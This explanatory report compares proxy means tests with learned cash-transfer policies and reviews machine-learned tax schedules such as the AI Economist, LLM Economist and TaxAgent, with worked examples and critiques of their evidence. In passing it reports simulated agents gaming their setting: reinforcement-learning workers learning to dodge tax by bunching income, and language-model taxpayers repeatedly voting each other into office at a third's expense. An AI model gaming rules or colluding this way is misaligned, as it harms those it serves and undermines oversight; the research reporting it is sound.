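A proxy means test first predicts consumption, then sets payments. A learned transfer policy chooses payments directly from the same data to minimise a stated loss, such as the total amount by which people remain below the poverty line. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) defines both rules formally. In the table, *x* is a household's observed traits, *Y* is its actual consumption and *B* is the budget per household.

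| | Proxy means test | Learned transfer policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the program learns | *μ*(*x*), the average consumption of households with traits *x* | *t*(*x*), the payment to households with traits *x* |
| Rule | Pay a fixed sum *T* if *μ*(*x*) ≤ *η*, otherwise nothing | Choose payments *t*(*x*) ≥ 0 that minimise the average of *L*(*Y* + *t*(*x*)) |
| Budget | Set *η* so that *T* times the share of households paid equals *B* | Keep the average payment at or below *B* |
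| What officials choose | The sum *T* | The loss *L* |

If the loss is the poverty gap and the poverty line is *c*, then *L*(*y*) is *c* − *y* for a household below the line and zero for one above it.

Suppose the poverty line is $2.00 a day and the government has $1.00 a day to divide among three households, A, B and C. Households that look like A always consume $1.40 a day, and those that look like B always consume $1.90. Half of those that look like C consume $1.00 and the other half $3.00, but nothing on record shows which are which. Under the proxy means test, the government pays 50 cents a day to each of the two households with the lowest predicted consumption.

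| Household | Predicted consumption | Expected gap before payment | Proxy means test pays | Expected gap left | Learned policy pays | Expected gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.40 | $0.60 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $0 |
| B | $1.90 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.10 | $0 |
| C | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.35 |
| Total | | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0.35 |

The learned policy gives A and B exactly what they need, because every cent up to that point is certain to reduce a gap. The remaining 30 cents go to C, where each cent has an even chance of helping. C therefore gets three times as much as B, even though C's predicted consumption is higher. Changing the size of the fixed payment would not improve the proxy means test's result in this case. Paying $1.00 to A alone, or 33 cents to each of the three, also leaves a total gap of 60 cents.

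The choice of loss can decide who gets anything. With a budget of only 10 cents, a policy that minimises the number of poor people pays B, who is easiest to lift over the line. A policy that minimises the squares of the gaps pays A, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. Paying either one reduces the plain poverty gap equally. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* proves that under realistic uncertainty, minimising the poverty rate can give less to households that are clearly poorer, but minimising the gap never does. A minister who told engineers to "reduce the poverty rate" might not realise that this could favour the poor people closest to the poverty line.

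### What learned transfers would cost

The researchers then estimated the cost of reducing extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $2.15 a day at 2017 prices, from 13% to 1% of the population. They used household surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. Some of the costs below are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Policy | Cost per year |
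|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of every household's consumption | $52 billion |
| Learned payments of any size | $211 billion |
| Learned payments of one size in each country | About $293 billion |
| Learned payments that depend only on region | About $306 billion |
| Equal payment to everyone, with the amount set by country | About $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day to everyone | About $1,110 billion |

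Imperfect information accounts for three-quarters of the $211 billion. Much of a learned policy's advantage over a typical programme comes from the size of its payments, and less from how it selects people. An ordinary proxy means test did about as well as a learned policy that paid every recipient the same amount, as long as the researchers also chose the test's payment size from the data. With payments as small as governments usually make, the test could not reduce poverty very far on any budget.

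These costs describe what is technically possible. They leave out administration and assume that the surveys are up to date and that people do not change their answers to get more money. The payments would equal 16% of national income for the average country in the study, so most of the countries would need help from abroad.

Yamin points out that when an agency pays according to predicted gaps, the largest payments go to households with the lowest predicted incomes, and some of those predictions are low only because of error. Yamin's rule pulls each estimate towards those of other households, more strongly when the estimate is imprecise. In simulations with data from nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget as a rule that treated the same predictions as exact.

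Yamin also measured how much of the benefit of perfect information each approach captured. Treating ordinary predictions as exact captured 14.6%. Switching to a more flexible machine-learning model raised that to 20.7%, while keeping the ordinary predictions but allowing for their uncertainty raised it to 24.5%. An agency could therefore gain more by allowing for the uncertainty in its existing predictions than by switching to a more flexible model, though it would still miss about three-quarters of the possible benefit.

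### Coverage, data or larger payments

A programme with extra money can pay more people, collect data on more households or make larger payments. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) compares these options using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Its hypothetical programme had data on 20% of households and paid $100 a year to 5% of them. Collecting data cost $13 per household.

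They first measured success by the number of poor households paid. By that measure, the programme already balanced data collection and payments well, and should have expanded both together as its budget grew. They then switched to a measure that values money more the poorer the recipient is, so that a small payment is worth eight times as much to someone with half the income. By this second measure, the best plan was to spend much of the early budget on data. When the share of households surveyed was fixed at 20%, the best plan by the same measure was to make large payments to few people on a small budget and smaller payments to many on a large one.

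Both measures are valid, but officials cannot tell whether they need more data until they choose one. The study also assumes that the programme can pay everyone it selects, but in rural Togo many of the poorest people never registered, and more data on registered people would not have helped them.

### Gaming a published rule

Once people know which behaviour affects a payment, some of them change it or lie about it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Indonesia in which asking about flat-screen televisions in a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned a benefit's formula, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. However, people seem more willing to lie about owning a television than to give one up. The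 same Indonesian research, also cited in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, found little evidence that eligibility rules changed what households bought.

Togo's rural programme was fairly safe from gaming the first time. The phone records used for scoring ended in September 2020 and people registered in November and December, so applicants could not change the behaviour that determined their scores. If the government repeated the programme, people who wanted to look poor could make fewer calls or make some on a second SIM card.

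Keeping the rule secret is the usual defence, and the Dutch state used the same argument for hiding its SyRI risk model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried to build a rule that would still work after people had read it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya, and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Their responses showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones.

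In their model, the effort of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, so changing by *d* units takes effort worth ½*cd*². If the rule pays *b* for each extra unit, a person gains most by changing *b*/*c* units. If everyone had the same *c*, the agency could subtract the effect of this change from everyone's score. But some people find changing easier, as participants who called themselves tech-savvy did, so the score starts to measure skill at gaming. The robust rule's weights account for these changes, and it generally relies less on behaviour that is easy to fake.

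The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. They showed the rule to only some participants. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that revealing a standard rule made it perform 23% worse, while revealing the robust rule made it perform only 9.3% worse. An agency that wants to keep its formula secret should therefore have to estimate how much disclosure would reduce accuracy, and whether a different formula would lose less.

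The experiment's results are encouraging, but its conditions differed from those of a benefit programme. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' incomes, so even the best rule predicted income poorly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that participants' responses varied widely, and that those who could not see the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Participants were also trying to look rich to win a small prize. People trying to look poor to receive months of income would have stronger reasons to learn which changes in behaviour work, and using a phone less may be easier than using it more.

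### The objections in Jordan

Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helps to fund, uses 57 indicators to rank families for cash support. In *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch objected that some of these are poor proxies for poverty. A family may need an old car to get to work, and a household with inefficient appliances may use more electricity than a richer one. Human Rights Watch also objected that the ranking disadvantages households in which a Jordanian woman has married a foreigner. Larger households rank as poorer, but her household counts as smaller than it is because she cannot pass on her citizenship as a man can.

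The World Bank's main argument for such programmes is that a limited budget relieves more poverty if it goes to the poorest people. This is a reply to the demand to pay everyone, but it does not justify using any particular indicator. Officials can test an indicator by visiting a random sample of families, measuring their consumption and checking whether the formula consistently ranks some groups, such as car owners, as richer than they are. The objection about citizenship concerns whom the programme counts as family, so more accurate weights would not resolve it.

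A person refused aid because of 1,000 measures of phone use has no single fact to dispute, whereas a family can dispute whether it owns a car and South African grant applicants could in principle explain a bank deposit. An appeal against a phone score therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a home visit or a short interview about the household's circumstances.

### Targeting or paying everyone

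Novissi's rural budget was about $4 million for 154,238 registrants. Split equally, this would have been about $26 each, while paying only 29% of them allowed about $89 per recipient. Aiken and colleagues found that every targeting method they tested could do more good than equal payments if the government chose the number of recipients and the payment size well. Their calculation gives much more weight to money that reaches the very poor, which favours targeting. It also leaves out any harm from disputes or resentment.

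Those harms may be large. Yamin cites a study of an Indonesian cash programme in which payments to ineligible people were associated with less participation in community groups and more crime. Failing to pay eligible people was not significantly associated with either. Equal payments to everyone avoid this problem because nobody is ineligible. They also need no label, give people no reason to hide assets such as a television, and don't exclude anyone because of a bad prediction.

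The case for targeting is strongest where few people are poor, because an equal payment then goes mostly to people who don't need it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* finds that in some of the poorest countries it covers, paying everyone the same amount costs little more than the best learned policy. A government there could reasonably choose the simpler programme and spare families the risk of a wrongful refusal. Elsewhere, paying by region is a possible compromise. Across the paper's 34 countries, it would cost about 45% more than learned payments based on household traits, but less than paying everyone. People could also easily check whether the programme had put them in the right region.

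An equal payment sent by mobile phone would still have missed Togolese people who had no SIM card or did not know about the programme. Reaching them requires in-person registration and another way to collect the money, whatever the eligibility rule.

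## Tax rates learned in simulation: the AI Economist and its successors

A learned tax schedule sets the rates everyone pays, unlike Togo's phone model, which chose who would receive a payment. No country can try thousands of schedules on its taxpayers, so researchers use a simulated economy to train the program that sets the rates. They usually judge the result against a formula the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001.

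### The Saez formula

High tax rates raise more money to share out, but they also give people less reason to earn. Saez worked out the marginal rate, meaning the share of an extra dollar that goes in tax, at which these effects balance. At income *z* it is

*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*)*e*(*z*)).

- *G*(*z*) is the value that society puts on an extra dollar for people earning more than *z*, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. It is a political choice. A government that cares mostly about the poor gives high earners a low *G*.
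- *a*(*z*) compares the number of people earning about *z* with the number earning more. A higher rate at *z* discourages the people who earn about that much but also collects money from everyone above them, so the formula allows a higher rate where *a* is small. In the top bracket, *a* is *m*/(*m* − *z*\*), where the bracket starts at *z*\* and the people in it earn *m* on average.
- *e*(*z*) is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%.

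Suppose the top bracket starts at $500,000 and the people in it earn $1.5 million on average, so *a* is 1.5. With *G* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.25, the best top rate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.5 × 0.25), or 70.6%.

Raising that rate by one percentage point shows why. If nobody changed their behaviour, the average person in the bracket would pay $10,000 more. That person's loss counts as only $1,000 in social welfare, so the net gain is $9,000. But the person now keeps 28.4 cents of each extra dollar instead of 29.4, a drop of 3.4%. With an elasticity of 0.25, income falls by 0.85%, or $12,750, and the government loses 70.6% of that in tax, which is also $9,000. The gain and the loss cancel, so a small change in either direction would not help.

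The formula uses only the income distribution, the elasticity and a choice of *G*, so it doesn't require a theory of why people work. But it treats the economy as a single period and assumes that changing the rate in one bracket doesn't affect anyone's earnings in another.

### Two levels of learning

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) looked for good schedules without making those assumptions. The researchers, most of them at the software company Salesforce, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Simulated workers learn how to earn a living, while a program called the planner learns what tax rates to set.

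Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A worker's score is the utility of its coins, with each further coin worth a little less, minus the effort it has spent. The simulation runs for ten tax years at a time:

1. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points. It can see market prices and what the workers own, but not how skilled they are.
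2. The workers gather, trade and build for 100 steps.
3. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.
4. The training algorithm regularly adjusts the workers' behaviour to raise their own utility, and the planner's to raise social welfare.

The researchers defined social welfare in two ways. One adds up the workers' utilities, giving more weight to those with low incomes. The other multiplies productivity, the total number of coins earned, by equality, which runs from 0 when one worker has everything to 1 when all have the same. In the project's first paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that a learned schedule raised equality by 47% and cut productivity by 11% compared with no taxes, so the product rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31). If the planner had been trained to maximise productivity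 alone, taxing workers would not have raised its score.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable, because the best tax rates depend on how workers behave and the best behaviour depends on the rates. Workers earn very little early in training, and if they also face heavy taxes and the full penalty for effort, they may learn to do nothing. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes at first and introduced the penalty gradually. In a second phase of a billion steps, they let the planner set rates of up to 10% and slowly raised that limit to 100%. The planner's early choices were close to random, so the workers experienced many tax schedules before it began to favour any of them.

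### What the planner found

The researchers began with an economy for which theory already gives the best tax schedule. Each of 100 workers chooses only how many hours to work, and no worker's best choice depends on anyone else's. The disutility of work grows with hours to the power of 3.5, which makes the elasticity 1 / (3.5 − 1), or 0.4, for every worker. Saez's assumptions hold here, and the learned rates closely matched his. This is good evidence that the training method can find the best schedule, but it has no bearing on whether the simulated workers resemble people.

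In the world with trade and building, the learned schedules beat the Saez schedule on both measures.

| Gain over the Saez schedule | Utility, weighted towards low incomes | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four workers | 8% | 12% |
| Ten workers | 2% | 8.6% |

The larger gains, in the right-hand column, are less impressive because they use a measure that Saez's formula was not designed to maximise; the formula maximises weighted utility. On that measure, even a simplified version of the US federal tax schedule often did better than Saez, especially with ten workers. The left-hand column gives a fairer comparison, and there the lead shrinks to 2% with ten workers. That 2% gain in utility does not mean a 2% gain in income, because utility has no natural zero and adding a constant to everyone's score would change the percentage.

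The 2020 paper had claimed a gain of 16% over Saez on equality times productivity. The simulation changed between the two papers, but the later one also used a stronger version of the Saez formula for comparison. Instead of putting an estimated elasticity into the formula, as they had in 2020, the researchers tried many values and kept whichever produced the best results.

With four workers, the planner on average set its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. The schedule was therefore neither progressive (rates rising with income) nor regressive (rates falling with income). Zheng and colleagues wrote that these simulated worlds were too complex for the schedules to be explained intuitively.

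"The AI Economist" presents the odd shapes of its tax schedules as evidence that the method adapts to its surroundings. When water divided the map in two, for instance, the best rates depended on which workers had started in the half with more resources. But this dependence also makes the rates specific to that map.

### Why the Saez schedule fell behind

Trade is part of the explanation. With four workers, only the most skilled earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate went up, this worker bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers, who made their living selling materials, earned less even though their incomes were far below the bracket. The Saez formula has no term for this effect.

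The researchers ran the simulated economy under a range of flat taxes, measured how total income changed and estimated an elasticity of 0.87. But the Saez schedule produced the most welfare when they entered a value of about 3. In the worked example above, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the top rate from 41% to 17%. The higher value makes up for what the formula leaves out, rather than measuring more accurately how workers respond to tax, and the researchers could find it only by simulating the whole economy with each value they tried.

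A finance ministry cannot do that. It would have to use something like the 0.87, and in this simulated world its Saez schedule would then do worse than the one the planner beat. In that sense the reported gains are conservative, but they depend on the simulation being right. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls them "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of schedules could change with a different measure of welfare, or if workers could respond to tax in ways the simulation does not include.

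### Tax avoidance by simulated workers

The high-earning workers learned, without being programmed to, to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on everything else.

| | Income in year 1 | Income in year 2 | Tax over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady earner | 160 | 160 | 152 |
| Uneven earner | 0 | 320 | 92 |

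Both workers earn 320 coins, but the uneven earner passes through the high-tax bracket only once and pays 60 coins less in tax. The workers did not vary their earnings this way under the US schedule, where rates rise with income, so uneven earnings push more money into high brackets. The planner trained alongside workers who were avoiding tax, so its gains already account for this avoidance.

The simulation counts every coin and collects the tax automatically, so a worker can't hide income, pass it off as something taxed more lightly or move to another country. A real schedule with a steep bracket in the middle would encourage all three.

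### The experiment with paid participants

Zheng and colleagues tested one learned tax schedule on people in 2020. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each participant controlled one worker in a simplified version of the simulated world for five minutes at a time. The groups played under four tax systems in random order: no tax, US federal rates, a Saez schedule and the learned schedule. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their utility, and earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

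The researchers nicknamed the learned schedule "Camelback" for its shape. They chose it from several trained models that had done at least as well as the other tax systems in simulation, and they did not retrain it for human players. It did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and significantly better than all three alternatives on welfare weighted towards the poorer players.

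That is a respectable result for rates learned entirely from software, but the researchers had to change the experiment considerably to get it. They switched off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable, so the experiment could not test the main reason the later paper gave for the Saez schedule's poor performance. Moving and gathering no longer took any effort. Participants also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided all the income cut-offs by three. The participants behaved in ways the simulated workers had not, such as blocking one another's way to resources or trapping a rival in a corner.

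The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 rounds because the group had produced fewer than 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or idle players. But taxes also affect production, so if a schedule discouraged people from working, this rule would have removed some of its worst rounds. Excluding rounds based only on connection records would have been safer. The two main findings also come from separate batches, with 51 rounds for equality times productivity and 60 others for weighted welfare.

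The researchers said at the time that they did not endorse the schedule for the real economy. Zheng and colleagues repeated the warning in 2021, writing that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They wanted larger simulations fitted to real data, and schedules that people can explain. Even with those improvements, a government would need a way to test a schedule on real taxpayers and a legitimate way to adopt it.

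### Language models as taxpayers

In the AI Economist, workers' utility depends only on coins and effort. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, replaced these workers with 100 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy gets a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder of a technology company who sees high taxes as a punishment for success, or a 45-year-old teacher who considers them a civic duty. The copies' earning power follows a distribution fitted to US census data, and each chooses how many hours a week to work.

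Another copy of the model acts as the planner. Its prompt lists earlier tax schedules and the welfare each produced, and it replies with changes of up to 20 percentage points per bracket. The models improve without retraining, only because the record of past attempts in their prompts gets longer.

In the paper's tests, this planner's tax schedule scored lower than a Saez schedule, contrary to the abstract's claim that the planner improves social welfare relative to Saez solutions. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% above current US rates, while a tuned Saez schedule scored 114% above them. The Saez schedule also scored higher in a simpler test with three brackets.

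The comparison was not independent, however, because the researchers found the tuned schedule by starting from the language model's answer and searching nearby for something better. They argue that the Saez method could not have reached the best schedule without that starting point. If so, the test compares one search with the same search plus some extra steps, which could hardly do worse. The result shows that the planner had not found the best rates, but it doesn't establish whether a language model designs taxes better than an economist with a formula and an estimated elasticity.

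The large gains over US rates also need careful interpretation. In the test with seven brackets, a worker loses utility whenever the language model predicts that the person in the biography would be dissatisfied with the tax. The researchers set this penalty so that one badly matched bracket halves utility. Some of the 93% gain may therefore come from Llama's predictions that simulated teachers and founders would approve of the new rates, and these predictions depend on what it has learned about such people's opinions.

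In another experiment the workers elected the planner. With three workers, two of them kept voting each other into office and left the third about 25% worse off.

Replacing Llama with GPT-4o raised the planner's score from 90% to 98% of the maximum welfare. Today's models are far more capable and would probably search even better. But better search would not show that a language model told to be a nurse changes its hours as real nurses do when taxes rise.

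### A planner without a stated target

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, also used language models both to simulate households and to set taxes. Each month, fifty simulated households decide how willing they are to work and how much to spend, and prices, wages and interest rates respond. Over the first 40 months of the 120-month simulation, the language model's taxes scored no higher than Saez or US rates on equality times productivity, but after that they scored higher.

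The prompt told the planner, a language model, to set tax rates to "build a society that you consider best for society". The researchers let the model choose the target, whereas the makers of most learned rules state one. They also measured success by a standard of their own, so it is unclear what the rates were meant to achieve.

The comparison with Saez is doubtful too. The general formula in the paper's appendix differs from the standard one and contains no welfare weights. It also gives a higher tax rate the more strongly people respond to tax, which is the opposite of what Saez found. The formula may be a misprint that the program never used, but if the program did use it, outperforming the resulting schedule means very little.

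A minister who consulted both the AI Economist and TaxAgent would get opposite answers about how taxes affect productivity. In the AI Economist, the economy without taxes always has the highest productivity, because taxes weaken the incentive to work. In TaxAgent, it has the lowest productivity and unemployment above 10%. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since TaxAgent measures productivity by average wealth rather than total income earned.

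### Larger and more realistic economies

Ten workers are too few to represent a country's income distribution. Rawat describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulation in which up to 10,000 households work, spend and save, with starting conditions fitted to US data. Learned tax policies outperformed those found by older optimisation methods, and the households again found ways to avoid tax. In the same simulation, a later learning method produced four times the GDP per person of a Saez schedule and 19 times that of the 2022 US federal schedule.

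Those results imply that switching from US rates to a Saez schedule would multiply GDP nearly fivefold, which is not credible for any tax reform. A simulation fitted to today's economy may still respond unrealistically to tax rates far from today's.

TaxAI's lead author has since tried to make the simulated households more realistic. In *Economic World Model* (2026), Mi, Ming and colleagues trained them to imitate decisions recorded in real household data. The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, and the model's forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 came within 0.8% of the actual figures. The model was worse at predicting sudden turns, such as the pandemic in 2020, and changes in individuals' working hours.

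The weakness over hours is serious for tax design because the elasticity in Saez's formula depends largely on how people change their work when the tax rate changes. A model can therefore reproduce spending almost perfectly and still recommend the wrong rates. As the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976, behaviour observed under one policy may not continue under another. The AI Economist was meant to avoid this problem, but imitation brings it back. Simulated households that copy past decisions behave realistically only under taxes similar to those in the records. Workers that learn to maximise their utility can adjust to a tax nobody has tried, although they may not behave like people.

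Language models that tested tax policies in the economic model before choosing one achieved 10.29% higher GDP in an epidemic scenario than language models that chose directly, and 8.89% higher GDP without the epidemic. But Mi and colleagues measured that GDP in simulation too. A planner that tests policies in a model should do better when it is evaluated in the same kind of model, whether or not the model is right about the economy.

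### Governments that compete for capital

All these planners govern an economy that nobody can leave. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead models two or more governments that set taxes at the same time, with capital moving to where it is taxed less. When capital is fully mobile, a government whose capital tax is five percentage points above the average loses 5% of its capital in a year. The researchers began with almost no capital mobility and increased it gradually to keep training stable.

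They compared their own learning method, MGPPO, with three existing ones, but not with a Saez schedule or any country's actual taxes. With two governments, MGPPO produced the highest GDP and the least inequality. With five, it still had the least inequality and the highest household consumption, but its GDP was the lowest of the four.

The policies the methods produced are more revealing than how the methods ranked. The table gives the results for two governments. The tax and spending settings are positions on a common scale from 0 to 100%, not actual rates. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0% meaning everyone has the same income.

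| Learning method | Income tax setting | Public spending setting | GDP (millions) | Household consumption (thousands) | Income Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 4% | 98% | 5.16 | 26.0 | 27.7% |
| MGPPO | 8% | 97% | 5.37 | 24.8 | 26.3% |
| MAPPO | 39% | 49% | 5.32 | 9.4 | 36.1% |
| MAA2C | 41% | 51% | 5.35 | 12.0 | 35.3% |

In the same simulated economy, GDP differed by only about 4% between the best and the worst learning method. But one method's income tax setting was ten times another's, and households consumed almost three times as much under some policies as under others. An official who saw only the GDP results would miss how much the choice of learning algorithm affects taxes and consumption.

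### How much depends on the random seed

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can end with different tax rates. The seed is a number that determines which random numbers the computer draws during training. These numbers affect the program's starting point, the actions it tries and, in the AI Economist, where wood and stone appear. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its starting point and can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that it has done so.

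Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training with ten seeds in some of their simulated worlds and five in the others, then reporting averages with standard errors. The results are good evidence that their method beats Saez on average in those worlds, but weaker evidence about any single schedule, because a standard error describes the precision of the average. With ten runs, the standard deviation of individual results is about three times the standard error (√10 ≈ 3.2).

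The average schedule can also be one that no run produced and nobody has tested. Suppose one run produces a 60% rate on income between $40,000 and $80,000 and a 20% rate on income between $80,000 and $160,000, and another run produces the reverse. The average is 40% in both brackets. Both runs might achieve the same social welfare, but a family earning $80,000 would pay $24,000 on the upper half of its income under one schedule and $8,000 under the other, and a random number would determine which.

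Policies with similar scores can make different decisions. Rawat trained two standard algorithms, with ten seeds each, on a textbook growth model whose exact solution is known. One scored only 1.5% below the exact solution on average, yet its choice of how much to consume was typically off by about 15% of the normal level. A real tax schedule would have no exact solution against which to detect such errors.

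What repeated runs show also depends on what the researchers repeat. Guo and colleagues report very narrow margins of error across 20 "evaluation seeds", with the income tax settings in the table varying by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They do not say that they trained each method 20 times, and the name suggests that they ran finished policies again under different random events. That tests whether a policy copes with good and bad luck, but they would have to train again from the beginning to see whether the same policy emerges. Wang and colleagues mention no repeated runs. They did replace the planner's language model with two others, and under one of these the planner's results slipped after month 100.

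Anyone who proposes a learned schedule should therefore train it with many seeds and publish every resulting schedule along with the average. They should also fix each schedule and train new simulated workers under it from scratch, because the AI Economist's planner and workers learned together, and its rates may suit those workers better than others. If different seeds produce nearly the same schedule, chance is no longer a reason to distrust it, although the simulation may still be wrong. If the schedules differ widely but score about equally, the simulation has only narrowed the choice, and people would have to decide among them on other grounds, such as who pays more under each.

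## From a simulated tax schedule to a real one

No government appears to have adopted a machine-learned tax schedule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of learned economic rules, describes the research as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Finance ministries use AI for narrower jobs. According to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*, they favour automation and forecasting over systems that recommend what to do. Brazil's treasury, for example, used AI to cut the work of classifying local government spending from 1,000 hours to eight.

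News reports about AI and tax are usually about enforcement or forecasting, and none of the three programs described here sets tax rates. Pakistan's tax reforms include software that flagged 840 high-risk cases for audit, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistan AI tax reforms in execution, FBR sees gains* (2026). Indonesia's tax office is building a dashboard to track rich people's assets, as Khalisha reports in *Government turns to AI to track wealthy taxpayers and their assets* (2026). Russia's finance ministry plans to forecast revenue with AI, according to Vedomosti's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026).

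### Behaviour, scale and the objective

Before using a learned schedule, a minister would need to know whether real people respond to it as the simulated ones did. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an economic game in which researchers worked around Lucas's objection to simulated people who copy past behaviour. The researchers recorded how people played, trained imitations of them, used the imitations to learn a new rule, tried it on new players and repeated the process. After about seven rounds, players preferred the learned rule to strong alternatives devised by people. If each round of a tax experiment took three years, seven rounds would take 21 years.

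A country also has far more kinds of people than a simulation with ten workers, and its income tax has to work alongside pensions, rent subsidies and child benefits, which the AI Economist did not include.

Finally, the objective in the code may not be what voters want. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that marginal rates in the original AI Economist study exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% on lower incomes. Poor workers may still have been better off once they received their share of the revenue, but few governments would propose such rates.

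One alternative is to train a program to win votes. In another game, players decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund then grew, and a program shared it out. Some players started with more coins than others. The program learned to reward players for the proportion of their coins they contributed and withhold money from those who contributed relatively little. Players voted for this scheme over several rivals, including some run by other players. But online players are not an electorate, and a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes leaves out deliberation and representative leadership.

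### Microsimulation: who wins and who loses

Governments already use tax-benefit microsimulation to estimate how a new schedule would affect a real population. A program applies the rules to each household in a representative sample. Analysts run it with the current rules and again with the proposed ones, then compare each household's income. Each household represents perhaps 1,500 similar ones, so the weighted differences add up to the cost of the reform. Sorting the households by income, age, region or family type shows who gains and who loses. This should be the first distributional check on any learned schedule, because it is inexpensive and affects nobody.

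The results should include a separate count of households that lose money, because averages hide their losses. If four-fifths of the poorest households gain £27.50 a month and the rest lose £60, the group still gains £10 a month on average.

The European Union's model, EUROMOD, covers every member state. It is static, meaning that it assumes people do not change their behaviour when the rules change (Sutherland and Figari, 2013). That makes it useful for testing a learned schedule. If the poorest fifth of households gain in the simulation that produced the schedule but lose in the static calculation, the case for the schedule depends on people changing their behaviour as the simulated workers did. Analysts can also combine EUROMOD with estimates of how taxes and benefits affect whether people work and how much, as *Welfare reform in European countries* did.

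The sample is another weakness, because household surveys include too few high earners and people under-report some kinds of income. HM Treasury's *HMT: Policy Engine UK* (2024) describes a test of PolicyEngine, an open-source model that uses machine learning to correct such data. It predicts incomes from tax records, then changes the weight of each household until the totals match official statistics. For national insurance, a British payroll contribution, nearly 60% of its results were within 0.5% of those from the Treasury's existing model. The income tax results were less promising, and the Treasury was not using PolicyEngine when it published the record. If it did use PolicyEngine, the machine-learned part of the check would also need an audit.

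### A pay rise that leaves a person poorer

A tax schedule can look reasonable until it is combined with an existing benefit. Suppose a learned schedule charges 35% on earnings above £10,000, and an existing benefit pays £6,000 a year, less 70p for every pound earned above £5,000.

| | Earns £12,000 | Earns £13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | £700 | £1,050 |
| Benefit | £1,100 | £400 |
| Income after tax and benefit | £12,400 | £12,350 |

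The extra £1,000 costs the worker £350 in tax and £700 in lost benefit, so they end up £50 worse off. The trap starts at £10,000, and a worker has to earn about £13,850 to have as much to live on as someone earning £10,000. Training in the AI Economist could not have taught the planner to avoid this combination, because the simulated workers received payments that did not shrink as they earned more.

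A list of winners and losers may not show this fault, because it holds everyone's earnings fixed. The worker on £12,000 might even be better off than today. To find the trap, analysts have to add £1,000 to each person's earnings and run the program again. Calculating work incentives is a standard use of models such as Britain's UKMOD. Even a static model can do this, although it cannot predict how people will respond.

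One remedy is to reduce the benefit according to earnings after tax. The worker would have £650 of the extra £1,000 after tax, lose 70% of that in benefit, and keep £195. But people with higher incomes would then still receive some benefit, so the government would have to pay more.

### The American negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1978, researchers ran four large American experiments to find out how people respond to such incentives. They tested a negative income tax, which pays a guaranteed sum to a family with no income and less to a family that earns something. If *G* is the guarantee, *t* the rate at which the payment shrinks and *Y* the family's income, the payment is

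*B* = *G* − *tY*.

On average, *t* was about 0.5 and *G* was near the poverty line, which for a family of four was $6,191 in 1977. At those values, a family earning $4,000 would have received $4,191.

The researchers randomly assigned low-income families to receive the payments or to serve as a comparison group. They also varied *G* and *t* between families, so the experiments tested more than one schedule.

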